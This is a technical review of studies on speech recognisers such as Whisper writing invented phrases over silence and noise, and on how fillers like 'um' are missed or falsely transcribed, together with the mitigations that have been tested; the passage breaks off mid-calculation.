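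The decoder chooses each token partly from those it has already written, so one "thank you" makes another fairly likely, and after three the pattern is strong. New speech sounds would normally break the pattern, but silence has none, so the decoder can get stuck in a loop. Zolkepli measured looping on 1,440 clips in which a sound unit repeats a known number of times. On 95% of the clips, Whisper large v3 wrote no more repeats than it should have. The faster Turbo version, whose decoder has four layers instead of 32, wrote at least 18 times the correct number on its worst 5%.

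Researchers can see part of this failure in a model's attention. When a recogniser transcribes correctly, its attention moves through the recording as the text grows. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) shows an example of invented text from Voxtral-3B, a recogniser built on a large language model. Its attention had concentrated on the first few frames of audio and stayed there.

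The problem may come from the encoder as well as the decoder. According to *Beyond Transcription* (2025), expectations from context arise inside the encoder and can override the acoustic evidence.

### What Whisper writes over noise

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large v3 on 301,317 sound files without speech. Most came from AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube clips, and the rest from three other collections. The researchers used the collections' labels to remove speech, singing and other voices. They also removed all music, because the labels did not reliably separate instrumental pieces from songs. They then added 9,301 files of silence, white noise and pink noise, lasting 0.1 to 30 seconds. They set the language to English, turned off random sampling so that a file would always give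 the same text, and ignored outputs that contained only punctuation.

Whisper wrote text for 121,378 (40.3%) of the files. About 9% of these outputs contained loops. The table shows the most common invented outputs after the researchers removed the repeats.

| Invented text | Share of inventions | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|
| thank you | 24.76% | 10.0% |
| thanks for watching | 10.32% | 4.2% |
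| so | 3.80% | 1.5% |
| thank you for watching | 2.58% | 1.0% |
| the | 2.50% | 1.0% |
| you | 2.24% | 0.9% |
| oh | 1.83% | 0.7% |

Two phrases therefore make up 35% of the inventions. At the other extreme, about 40,000 different texts appeared only once.

The kind of sound made little difference. The share of files for which Whisper wrote text ranged from 31% for background and environmental sounds to 49% for sounds with no clear source, though animal noises produced more loops and the occasional "meow". Length mattered more: when the researchers cut or joined 200 of the files to set lengths, Whisper wrote text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at 30 seconds. After cutting, a sound led to the same text as before in less than a third of cases, so the sound does not determine which phrase Whisper writes.

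Noise around speech has a similar effect. Barański and colleagues took 80 read sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before them, after them or both. They detected loops or stock phrases in 0.3% of the transcripts with one second of added sound, 11.9% with ten seconds and 44.5% with 30 seconds. Across all lengths, the rate was 17.1% for pure silence and 21.1% for noise, so a long pause in an otherwise clear recording can cause these errors.

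Whisper did worse when it compared more candidate transcripts before choosing one. With five candidates instead of one, the detection rate rose from 19.5% to 28.2%, and stock phrases went from a quarter of the detections to half. A wider search is better at finding the model's most probable text, which on silence is often a stock phrase.

Other studies report very different rates for Whisper large v3, mainly because they count different things. The table compares four measurements.

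| Study | Recordings | What counts as invented | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | UrbanSound8K | any text left after the no-speech check | 76.08% |
| Wang and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | any output | 99.97% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | the same 42 clips | any output, even a full stop | 100% |

A rate of invented text means little unless it comes with a definition of what was counted, because a stray full stop is harmless to most readers but an invented sentence is not. Wang and colleagues found that "so" made up 55% of the outputs on UrbanSound8K and that 8.5% of the invented outputs were longer than five tokens.

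### Invented sentences in interviews

The best-known study of the problem is *Careless Whisper* (2024), by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues. The study used interviews with 437 speakers from AphasiaBank, a research archive of recordings of people with and without aphasia. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's hosted Whisper in April and May 2023.

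Invented text often changed from one run to the next, so the researchers picked out segments where the April and May transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more text than the human transcript. They then checked these segments by hand. In one, the speaker talked about picking up bread and peanut butter. The April transcript added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the May transcript mentioned an egg wash instead.

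The check confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Some of them failed in both runs, which gave 312 faulty transcripts. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of these harmful:

- 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes.
- 13% contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses.
- 8% imitated an authority, for example by thanking viewers or giving a web address.

Some transcripts fell into more than one group. The researchers acknowledge that the method misses any invented text that came out the same both times, so the true rate was probably higher than 1.4%. Short stock phrases such as "thank you" are the most likely to repeat exactly.

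Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the comparison group, a statistically significant difference. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses explained it. On average, 41% of the aphasic speakers' audio contained no voice, against 15% for the comparison group. But within each group, segments with invented text had only slightly more non-vocal time than those without (42.4% against 40.6% with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% without).

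In a regression that also accounts for age, education, number of words and other factors, the coefficient for the share of non-vocal time is 0.951. Raising that share from 15% to 41% therefore multiplies the odds of invented text by e^(0.951 × 0.26), or about 1.3. Aphasia itself was no longer significant at the 5% level. Pauses thus account for part of the gap, but their effect in these short segments was modest. The padding experiment by Barański and colleagues suggests that much longer pauses would matter more.

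By December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments. Koenecke and colleagues also sent the 187 segments to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, found no comparable inventions and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That conclusion was too strong, because they had chosen segments on which Whisper failed, and another recogniser could fail on different ones.

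### Seven recognisers on difficult clips

HALAS, the collection of annotated company earnings calls, shows that other recognisers invent text too. Barański and colleagues ran four versions of Whisper and three NVIDIA models on the same recordings. For each model, the table shows how many of the 3,611 clips contained invented text and how much of that text came from the model's ten most common phrases.

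| Recogniser | Clips with invented text | Share from ten commonest phrases |
|---|---|---|
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | 48% |
| Whisper large v3 | 23.8% | 59% |
| Whisper large v3 Turbo | 29.4% | 66% |
| Canary 1B Flash | 30.4% | 34% |
| Canary 1B | 33.6% | 44% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 33.7% | 83% |
| Whisper large v2 | 43.8% | 53% |

Parakeet, a transducer, steps through the audio frame by frame but still invents words. Loops were rare, occurring in 1.1% of clips on average.

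Thirteen words and phrases appeared in the inventions of all seven models: "you", "okay", "thank you", "good", "the", "thank", "but", "that", "yeah", "and", "ahead", "question" and "you know". Most are common in any conversation, while you would expect "ahead" and "question" in a call where an operator invites the next question. Even common words can change the meaning of a transcript, as when an invented "yeah" makes a pause look like agreement. A language model graded the inventions and, even for the mildest recognisers, rated more than a quarter as severe because they changed or contradicted the meaning.

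Zolkepli offers another possible reason for the overlap. Developers often train new recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after removing text it is known to invent. The new model gets Whisper's good transcripts but never learns that an empty stretch of audio should produce no text. Zolkepli infers this from how developers build the training data and did not test the resulting recognisers.

### Why HALAS rates are not everyday rates

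To get many invented words to study, Barański and colleagues chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed most. They ran all seven recognisers on 57,390 segments and compared each pair of transcripts. The 3,611 clips in HALAS are about 6% of the segments, and many last only a few seconds.

Whisper large v3 invented text in 858 of these segments. If it invented nothing in the rest of the collection, its overall rate would be 1.5%, so the everyday rate for these calls probably lies between 1.5% and 23.8%, most likely near the lower end.

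Other collections show how much the rate depends on the recording. Zolkepli ran Whisper large v3 on 8,000 clips from each of seven collections and counted only two clear signs of invention: a token repeated six or more times in a row, and words in audio where a voice activity detector (VAD) found no speech. This definition is narrower than the one in HALAS.

| Recordings | Clips with invented text |
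|---|---|
| AudioSet (YouTube, not cut to speech) | 54.70% |
| AMI (meetings, distant microphones) | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech (podcasts and YouTube, cut to speech) | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 (the source of HALAS) | 0.39% |
| VoxPopuli (parliament) | 0.05% |

AudioSet and GigaSpeech both contain YouTube recordings, but GigaSpeech leaves out the stretches between speech, where most invented words would occur. Standard test sets also leave them out, so invented words seem rarer in tests than they are for someone who records a whole meeting.

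Waldendorf and colleagues found a similar range with two recognisers built on large language models. Both invented text in 1.1% of English clips from parliament, but in 15.8% and 20.6% of clips from telephone conversations. A program flagged invented text by combining word error rate (WER) with a score for changed meaning. On parliamentary clips that people had checked, it found only 44% of the inventions. On phone calls, it may also have counted some badly misheard sentences as inventions.

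### Dropping audio without speech

A voice activity detector (VAD) can help by removing silence before the audio reaches the recogniser. It estimates the probability of speech in each short window of audio, and the software sends on only the parts whose probability passes a threshold. But the VAD may also discard quiet speech.

Mansoor and colleagues measured both effects in their dictation study by running Whisper in nine setups on ten clips with only silence or background noise and 16 messages whispered by one speaker. They also tested six of the setups, and OpenAI's streaming Whisper, on whispered readings by 107 speakers from the public EARS collection. In some setups the VAD only splits the audio into segments, while in others it also drops what it classifies as silence.

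| Whisper setup | Clips without speech that got text (of 10) | WER, 16 whispered messages | WER, 107 whispering speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted, Silero VAD only cuts | 6 | 10.1% | 11.5% |
| Self-hosted, Silero VAD drops audio | 0 | 51.4% | 38.3% |
| Self-hosted, TEN VAD only cuts | 6 | 10.2% | 9.5% |
| Self-hosted, TEN VAD drops audio | 2 | 10.7% | 14.4% |
| Second deployment, Silero VAD drops audio | 0 | 80.7% | 42.9% |
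| Second deployment, no VAD on the user's device | 0 | 61.1% | 32.8% |
| OpenAI Whisper-1, whole recording | 10 | 7.7% | – |
| OpenAI Whisper-1, only segments with speech | 0 | 23.4% | – |
| OpenAI streaming Whisper | 0 | 8.9% | 2.1% |

Whisper-1, OpenAI's service for complete recordings, wrote text for all ten clips without speech, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." It was also the most accurate on whispered speech. The self-hosted model wrote a full stop or "so" for six clips.

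Dropping the audio that Silero didn't class as speech stopped this, but it raised the WER on whispered messages from 10.1% to 51.4%, with 44.6% of the words missing. The WER rose because whispering doesn't vibrate the vocal folds, and Silero classed only 37% of the whispered windows as speech. With TEN, which classed 79% of them as speech, the WER was 10.7%. Lowering Silero's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 only reduced its WER to 41.1%.

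The exact figures are uncertain because the 16 messages come from a single speaker, but the EARS results confirm the large loss with Silero. They also suggest a small loss with TEN, which could be chance. TEN may be worse at rejecting background babble. It classed 97% of windows with babble as speech, against 80% for Silero, but Mansoor and colleagues did not test what Whisper writes when given that audio.

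The second deployment lost whispered words even without the VAD on the user's device, probably because its server runs its own speech detection. OpenAI's streaming Whisper did well on both silence and whispers, but it had left out more than 90% of words in babble. No setup was best on everything. Whisper-1 took 1.85 seconds to return its text, compared with 0.36 seconds for the self-hosted model.

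Silero works much better on ordinary voices. In the non-speech study, Barański and colleagues padded read sentences with new sounds, and the recogniser added so much text that the unprocessed transcripts had a WER of 104.8%. Removing the non-speech parts with Silero lowered the WER to 8.0%, while WebRTC, an older detector, lowered it only to 68.3%.

How much noise a VAD lets through also depends on the sounds. Wang and colleagues found that Silero correctly classified only 61% of the clips in ESC-50, a collection of everyday sounds. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested WhisperX, a version of Whisper with a VAD in front, on ESC-50 and two other collections, and it produced text for only 5.24% of clips on average. These figures are compatible because Whisper may reject some of the noise that a VAD lets through.

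A VAD also cannot remove invented text that replaces real speech. On two short Spanish clips, the self-hosted Whisper wrote a stock phrase such as "Muchas gracias" in place of everything the speaker said.

### Deleting known phrases

Whisper reuses a small set of phrases, so software can search for them in the finished transcript. Barański and colleagues built a list of these phrases from the text Whisper invented in their non-speech study. They kept only phrases that appeared at least five times and were unusual in English, meaning that a separate language model trained on Wikipedia text assigned them a log probability below −10.

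The list of phrases to remove includes "thanks for watching", which scores −13.32, but not "thank you", which scores −9.22, or "so", "you" and "okay". Adding "thank you" would delete the many real ones in conversation, such as when a patient thanks the doctor. But leaving it off means the invented ones stay in the transcript too, and "thank you" is the most common invention, at a quarter of the total.

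The filter first removes loops and then deletes every phrase on the list. An optional step lines up a suspicious phrase with the audio and checks whether its speech sounds last a plausible time. On the padded sentences, the filter lowered the WER from 104.8% to 17.1%, and the filter and Silero together lowered it to 6.5%. The study reports no detected inventions after filtering, but this follows from the method, since the detector looks for the same loops and phrases that the filter deletes.

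Results are much weaker when the list comes from other recordings. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a list from part of ESC-50 and applied it to new clips. The share of clips with text fell from 44.25% to 38.75% on the rest of ESC-50 and from 76.08% to 75.41% on UrbanSound8K. Their list came from only 1,200 clips, so this was a small-scale test.

Zolkepli combined four public lists of invented phrases into one with 40,891 entries in 100 languages and tested when a match reliably indicates invented text. On clips where a VAD had found no speech, 53.6% of the outputs from Whisper large v3 exactly matched a phrase on the list. On clips with speech from the same collection, about 20% also matched, and some of those phrases may really have been spoken. The list is therefore safest to use on audio that a VAD has marked as empty. It can also be adapted to the speaker. Software can safely delete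 "subtitles by" from a doctor's dictation, but someone transcribing video blogs needs to keep "thanks for watching".

### Changing the model

A different approach is to alter Whisper itself. Each layer of its decoder has 20 self-attention heads, components that decide how much weight to give each earlier token. Wang and colleagues suspected that only some heads cause the invented output, so they switched off one head number at a time and measured how often Whisper invented text on UrbanSound8K. Switching off head 1 reduced the rate by more than 30%. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together reduced it from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised the WER on the clean part of LibriSpeech from 2.12% to 3.57%.

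To avoid that loss, Wang and colleagues kept all the heads and retrained only those three in every layer. They made five passes through 105 hours of noise and music, always paired with an empty transcript. The resulting model, Calm-Whisper, wrote something on 15.51% of the UrbanSound8K clips. WER rose by only 0.07 points on the clean part of LibriSpeech and by 0.06 on the harder part. Inventions longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. When they retrained the whole decoder on the same material, the rate of invented output fell to 0.01%, but the WER rose to 100%, so the model was useless as a recogniser.

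LibriSpeech consists of full sentences in a clear voice, so tests on it cannot show whether Calm-Whisper deletes quiet words or a short, real "thank you". Zolkepli's tests suggest that this is a risk for models trained to write nothing when nobody is speaking. A Malay version of Whisper Turbo, trained with added noise clips, wrote words on 9.3% of voice-free clips, against 80.7% for Turbo itself. But it recovered only 41.1% of stock phrases that were actually spoken, against 68.0% for Turbo, and wrote nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech.

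Zolkepli trains recognisers on both noise with empty transcripts and synthetic voices speaking the stock phrases with correct transcripts. In 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether they received the spoken phrases, the models that received them wrote fewer words on audio without speech in 31 pairs and recovered more of the phrases in 32. The best model wrote words on 2.4% of the clips without speech, down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8%.

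It still wrote words on 47.8% of a harder set of voice-free recordings, compared with nearly all for Whisper large v3. Its word error rate on LibriSpeech rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398. The same speech synthesisers produced the spoken phrases for both training and testing, so the gain may be smaller with real voices.

It is also possible to change the decoder's calculations without any retraining. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared its internal state h on noise clips that led to invented text with its state on clips that did not. They extracted the few directions B in which the two groups differ most, and then removed those directions during transcription:

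h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

α sets the strength of the change, which the software applies only if Whisper's no-speech probability is at least 0.05. This leaves most clear speech alone. With the change, the share of clips for which Whisper large v3 wrote text fell from 44.25% to 8.38% on ESC-50 and from 76.08% to 2.74% on UrbanSound8K. However, WER on clean LibriSpeech rose from 4.06% to 6.17%, and the software rejected 2.86% of the spoken clips entirely. WhisperX did slightly worse on noise, but it had a WER of 2.67% and rejected no speech. A separate VAD is therefore still the better choice for clear recordings.

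Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, made a similar change in the encoder and reduced the rate for Whisper large v3 from 86.88% to 27.33%. Since changes to either half of the network help, the problem does not seem to be in just one place.

### Flagging invented text

If a recogniser cannot avoid inventions, software might at least mark them for a person to check. HALAS provides a difficult test, because its clips contain real speech and a detector has to separate inventions from ordinary mishearings. Detectors receive an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged clips that really contain inventions) and recall (the share of inventions that the detector finds):

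F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Barański and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal state of Whisper large v3's decoder. One using a single layer scored 53.1%, and one using three layers scored 56.1%, with a precision of 53.9% and a recall of 58.5%. Two large language models that compared the output with the reference transcript scored about 41%.

The three-layer detector's precision would be much lower on everyday recordings. Judging by the published figures, about 15% of the test clips contained inventions, and the detector wrongly flagged about 9% of the others. If 15 of every 1,000 ordinary clips contained inventions, the detector would find 9 of them at the same rates and raise about 86 false alarms, so about nine flags in ten would be wrong. Easier recordings would probably cause fewer false alarms, but nobody has measured how many.

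*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) compared more detectors on the same data. A classifier that used Whisper's average confidence, the repetitiveness of the text and the no-speech probability scored 23.6%. Whisper uses these values by default to decide whether to retry or reject a transcript, so its default safeguard is weak on real speech. Classifiers based on features of the text scored up to 62.8%, but only with a reference transcript, which a user normally doesn't have. Without one, the best score was 37.7%.

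A network that read the decoder's internal states over the whole transcript scored between 62% and 66% without a reference. Combining it with the text classifier gave the best result, 68.3%, but this again needs the reference. About 12% of the inventions were missed by every type of detector, and almost all of these were single words such as "was" or "the".

Waldendorf and colleagues based their detectors on the model's attention, such as how much goes to the audio and how much to the text already written. On parliamentary speech, their best detector for Voxtral-3B scored 64%, compared with 42% for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty. It did not transfer well to other recordings. One detector for the other recogniser, Qwen-2-Audio, flagged 76% of the telephone clips, although only about 21% contained inventions. The simple uncertainty measure did better on those clips.

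## When is an "um" in a transcript false?

"Um" and "uh" are hesitation markers, or fillers. People make these sounds while planning what to say next, which shows listeners that they haven't finished speaking. Most readers don't miss fillers when a transcript leaves them out. But some users need them, such as researchers who look for signs of dementia in speech, and a false "um" makes their measurements wrong.

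In *Umm... With Transformers?*, Porupski, Dropuljić and Ljubešić (2026) ran an automatic filler detector on 3,889 hours of speeches from four parliaments. Speakers used 1.4 fillers a minute in Serbia, 1.8 in Croatia, 2.9 in Czechia and 3.5 in Poland. A speaker used about 35% fewer when talking one syllable per second faster than usual. For English, the paper cites a study of people working on a task together, in which women used 2.07 fillers per 100 words and men 3.04, including some fillers other than "um" and "uh".

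### Four events that look alike

An "um" in a transcript is false if the speaker never made the sound. The table shows how four events that can look like filler errors score against a verbatim reference transcript and against a clean one. The last column shows the score if the evaluator first deletes fillers from both the transcript and the reference.

| Event | Speaker | Output | Verbatim reference | Clean reference | Fillers deleted |
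|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed filler | take um two tablets | take two tablets | deletion | correct | correct |
| Noise written as a filler | take (breath) two tablets | take um two tablets | insertion | insertion | correct |
| Weak word written as a filler | take a tablet | take uh tablet | substitution | substitution | deletion |
| Real filler, clean reference | take um two tablets | take um two tablets | correct | insertion | correct |

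An "um" in a transcript is false when the speech recognizer wrote it in place of a noise or a weakly spoken word. Without a verbatim reference transcript, someone has to listen to the recording to tell whether the speaker said "um" or only took a breath.

### Why recognisers leave real fillers out

Most of the evidence concerns missed fillers. Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, tested Qwen3-ASR, an open recogniser from Alibaba, on recorded meetings containing 3,067 fillers, and it transcribed 7% of them. It transcribed 23% of the fillers in a second set, in which one person reads conversational transcripts aloud. But when it did write a filler, it was right 93% of the time in the meetings and 99% in the second set.

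Other recognisers also omit fillers. For *Comparing ASR Systems in the Context of Speech Disfluencies*, Teleki, Dong and colleagues had three people transcribe the first two minutes of ten podcasts by hand. The clips contained 18 fillers. WhisperX transcribed six of them and Google's recogniser none, though the Google transcripts date from 2020 and its current service may perform differently. *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) reports that only 7% of Whisper's transcripts contain any filler in a dataset built for recognising hesitancy. The researchers recovered some of the lost information from the timestamps, because a deleted filler leaves a gap between pieces of text.

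The cause is mostly the text that recognisers learn from. Whisper's training transcripts include many video subtitles, which usually leave fillers out. Even people trying to write everything down skip them. Teleki and colleagues point out that the original transcribers of Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls, missed some fillers and put others in the wrong place.

In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) tested the effect of training text directly by training copies of Whisper medium on mixtures of verbatim and clean transcripts, with a verbatim share from 0 to 100%. When the share was between 15% and 85%, the models sometimes wrote hesitations, repeats and broken-off words and sometimes left them out, and users could not choose which.

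They then added tags that marked each training transcript as verbatim or clean. With the tags, the model's F1 score for these features stayed at about 80% when only 10% of the transcripts were verbatim. Without them, its score on the same mixture was 2%. In another test, they froze Whisper's existing weights and trained only the new tags and labels on English recordings. The F1 score on German speech rose from 10% to 79%, so Whisper could already detect most of these features and needed only a signal to write them.

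Kim found something similar in Qwen3-ASR by making the model follow the correct text and checking how it ranked the filler at 559 points where the speaker had used one. The filler usually ranked second or third, behind the next real word. It ranked above that word at most of these points in the middle layers of the decoder (17 to 19 of 28), but at only 19% of them by layer 23. The recogniser therefore detects many of these sounds, but its later layers rank the next word higher.

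### When a filler damages the next word

A missed filler can also change the words around it. *WhisperD* (Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons, 2025) reports that Whisper sometimes treats a filler as part of the following word. When a person with dementia said "uh distinct", Whisper wrote "staked", which left a strange word in the transcript and no sign of the hesitation.

The damage may not be common, however. In *What the Filler?*, Wepner, Eckert and colleagues (2025) took 46 Austrian German utterances containing a filler and made a second version of each with the filler replaced by silence. Nine recognisers and 54 people transcribed them. Removing the filler made no significant difference to the errors on the other words. Breaking off a sentence and starting a new one did more harm. The sample is small, and four of the nine recognisers had extra training on recordings from the same collection,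 so the result does not rule out fusions like "staked" in other kinds of speech.

### Recognisers that keep fillers

Some recognisers aim to transcribe everything a speaker says. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a version of Whisper retrained on verbatim transcripts. On read speech, its WER is within one percentage point of Whisper large v2's, so the retraining did little harm to ordinary recognition.

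In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (November 2026), Wormald and Harrington ran CrisperWhisper on five minutes of conversation with each of thirteen young British men. It transcribed 93% of their fillers correctly. It did worse on repeated or abandoned phrases (73–78%) and worse still on repeated or broken-off words (30–56%).

The 93% may be a little high. The researchers made the reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output, and mistakes are easy to miss in text that looks plausible. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) used the same recordings in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* and report that they overlooked several errors in their first rounds of checking, despite extensive training in phonetics. The men also wore microphones in a quiet room, so the figure doesn't show how well CrisperWhisper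 works in noise.

Wagner and colleagues compared several recognisers on one English and one German test set. Wagner and Zusag also worked on CrisperWhisper. The table shows the F1 score for fillers and the WER on the English set against two references.

| Recogniser | Filler F1, English | Filler F1, German | WER, verbatim reference | WER, clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 14.3% | 13.7% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
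| NVIDIA Canary 1B | 24.2% | 13.9% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| CrisperWhisper | 81.7% | 71.7% | 6.4% | 20.5% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 92.5% | 22.3% | 4.9% | 21.1% |
| Tagged model from Wagner and colleagues | 90.1% | 95.3% | 4.0% | 9.4% |

AssemblyAI's F1 for fillers is 92.5% in English but 22.3% in German, so a good score in one language does not guarantee a good score in another. The English recordings all come from one person reading conversational transcripts, the same reader as in Kim's second test, and the German set has only 202 utterances, so other voices could give quite different results.

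Retraining on a small amount of suitable speech also helps. Akinrintoyo and colleagues retrained Whisper on 11.4 hours of speech from people with dementia, with the fillers left in the transcripts. On speakers the model had not heard before, the share of fillers that the medium version wrote rose from 4% to 70%, and its WER fell from 39% to 24%. Part of that fall probably comes from writing the fillers, since the reference transcripts include them. A simpler method is to give Whisper a prompt that encourages it to write fillers. *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* (2024) tuned such a prompt on a small test set, but Whisper still missed some fillers.

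Kim's own method uses Qwen3-ASR's internal states to add "uh" or "um" between the recognised words, without changing the recogniser or any of those words. It takes 14% more time. In the meetings, it raised the share of spoken fillers that appeared in the transcript from 7% to 74%, and 93% of the transcribed fillers were correct.

The user can set how probable a filler must be before the method adds it to the transcript. Raising this threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 reduced the number of false fillers in the meeting transcripts from 300 to 52, but increased the number of missing ones from 594 to 1,709.

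### Labelling fillers in the training data

If training text decides whether a recogniser writes fillers, the way that text labels them may also matter. In *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of labelling them by retraining Whisper large v3 Turbo three times on the same 3,900 recordings of people learning English. One set of transcripts left the fillers out, one marked each with a generic "#", and one had the actual "um" or "uh". They tested the models on 3,200 other recordings and deleted all fillers before scoring, so the results measure only how well each model recognised the other words.

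| Fillers in the training transcripts | WER | Missing words |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| Generic tag | 7.2% | 2.5% |
| Exact filler | 5.5% | 1.2% |

Exact labels gave the lowest WER, 11% below that of the model trained without fillers. A likely reason is that a model trained on text without fillers has to learn to ignore a clearly audible sound, and may then ignore some real words too. The drop in missing words from 1.6% to 1.2% fits this explanation.

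But punctuation may account for some of the gain over transcripts without fillers, because only the transcripts with generic or exact labels kept it. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash inferred the exact labels from the audio and the tagged transcripts, at a cost of about $5, so any mistakes it made are in the training data. Each result also comes from a single training run.

The difference between generic and exact labels is better evidence, because both sets of transcripts had punctuation. Lin and colleagues suggest that "#" is too abstract or groups different sounds together. Wepner and colleagues cite older work in which a single symbol for all fillers lowered WER in Japanese and in English speech addressed to computers. The poor result for "#" may therefore be specific to Whisper, which had already learned other uses for that character.

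### Real fillers that count as errors

Correctly transcribed fillers count as errors if the reference leaves them out. In the comparison by Wagner and colleagues, AssemblyAI had the lowest WER of the four existing recognisers against the verbatim reference (4.9%) and the highest against the clean one (21.1%). The clean reference also leaves out repeats and false starts, so fillers account for only part of the difference.

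Two reference transcripts of the same speech can differ by more than a good recogniser's error rate. Wagner and colleagues used a language model to remove the hesitations, repeats and false starts from verbatim transcripts of two common test sets. The clean and verbatim versions differed by 3.7% of words for TED talks and 12.1% for meetings. Whisper's word error rate on the TED talks was 5.7% or 7.3%, depending on which version was the reference.

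The dictation study by Mansoor and colleagues shows how easily this leads to a wrong conclusion. In their quiet English recordings, 8.1% of ElevenLabs' words were extra compared with the script the reader was given. The reader had repeated and corrected some words, so the researchers also made a "spoken" reference by correcting the script against the audio. Compared with this reference, 5.7% of the words were extra. They conclude that most of the extra words "were not said".

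An "um" that is missing from the spoken reference is not necessarily false, because that reference leaves out fillers and broken-off words, which ElevenLabs writes by default. If the reader said "um" and ElevenLabs wrote it, the word still counts as extra against both the script and the spoken reference. The spoken reference may also lack some repeats that the reader did say. A program proposed adding a word only where at least three systems had written it, and a listener then accepted or rejected the proposals. The listener also corrected six messages by hand, but could still have missed a repeat that only ElevenLabs wrote.

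The study's other figures give a rough estimate of how many of the extra words were fillers. When Mansoor and colleagues applied Whisper's normalisation rules, which delete fillers and standardise numbers, ElevenLabs' WER on quiet English fell by 3.5 points. Number formats account for at least 0.6 points of its errors, which leaves up to 2.9 points for fillers, about half of the 5.7%, though the rules also standardise spelling and contractions. The rules delete real and false fillers alike, so we can't tell from this estimate how many the reader actually said, but someone could find out by listening to the recordings, which are public.

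ElevenLabs and Gemini both offer a setting that removes fillers, repeats and false starts. Measured against the script, ElevenLabs' setting reduced extra words from 8.1% to 1.4% and word error rate (WER) from 12.8% to 5.1%. Measured against the spoken reference, its WER fell from 8.8% to 4.5%. Gemini's setting reduced extra words from 3.7% to 0.7%, measured against the script.

These settings can make transcripts less accurate in other languages. ElevenLabs' clean-up raised WER from 34.8% to 66.0% on 20 clips of Saudi Arabic, and from 61.8% to 79.4% on 20 clips of Emirati Arabic. In recordings that switched between English and another language, transcripts lost one of the two languages in 80% of cases with the clean-up and 62% without it. Someone who wants to remove only the "um"s should therefore test the setting on their own language first.

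### Can a breath become an "um"?

A recogniser could plausibly write a breath, a cough or a lip-smack as "um", because these are short sounds that occur in pauses, where a model trained on verbatim text is likely to output fillers. The direct evidence for this is weak, because the studies here measure related things instead. A good test would play isolated breaths, coughs and room noise to verbatim recognisers in several languages and count the fillers they write.

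The "thank you" and "okay" that Whisper invents over noise are little help here, because Whisper rarely writes "um" even when someone says it.

The recordings of the thirteen British speakers are more useful because CrisperWhisper does write fillers. Harrington and colleagues counted 1,341 errors in about 65 minutes of speech, of which around 4%, or roughly 54, were added words. Of these, 79% were function words such as "a" and "him", so at most about 11 could have been false fillers. Some of the added words were hesitations or repeats, but they give no separate count. False fillers were therefore rare in a quiet room, unless the researchers left some uncorrected when they edited the recogniser's output. The rate could be very different in a noisier place, such as a café or a ward.

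The evidence for other languages is just as indirect. The German F1 scores above combine missed and false fillers, so they cannot show how often a system transcribed a noise as "äh".

Wagner and colleagues gave their tagged model labels to use for such sounds instead of "um". They inserted coughs, breaths, lip-smacks and similar noises into the pauses of 30,000 clean recordings and labeled each sound in the transcript. The model's F1 for these sounds was 87.3% in English and 89.5% in German, while CrisperWhisper scored zero in both languages because it has no labels for them. Wagner and colleagues do not report how often CrisperWhisper wrote a filler instead.

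### Weak words written as "uh"

The evidence is somewhat better that recognisers confuse fillers and weak words. In ordinary speech "a" is usually the same short vowel as "uh", and "and" often shrinks to little more than "n". Fillers differ mainly in that they tend to last longer and often have a pause beside them. Training on verbatim text also raises the probability the recogniser assigns to "uh" regardless of the audio, so it can transcribe a slightly drawn-out "a" as a filler.

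Kim drew 60 apparent false fillers from the meetings, and two language models examined them. Most were not false fillers, including 37 words such as "hmm" that the scoring program had counted as fillers. Of the 17 clear errors, 13 had an "uh" next to "a" or "the". The language models had only the transcripts, so they could not check whether a breath or a stretched vowel had caused the error.

Kim's method only adds fillers and never replaces a word, so these errors look like "uh a dog" rather than "uh dog". A recogniser that chooses between "uh" and "a" could produce "uh dog", which also removes a real word. Kim's sample contains no clear case of "and" becoming a filler.

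### How false fillers distort a count

Even a recogniser that finds nearly every filler can give the wrong total. Suppose a speaker uses 4 fillers per 100 words. A recogniser misses 7% of them, as CrisperWhisper did, and adds 2 false ones per 100 words:

4 × 0.93 + 2 = 5.72

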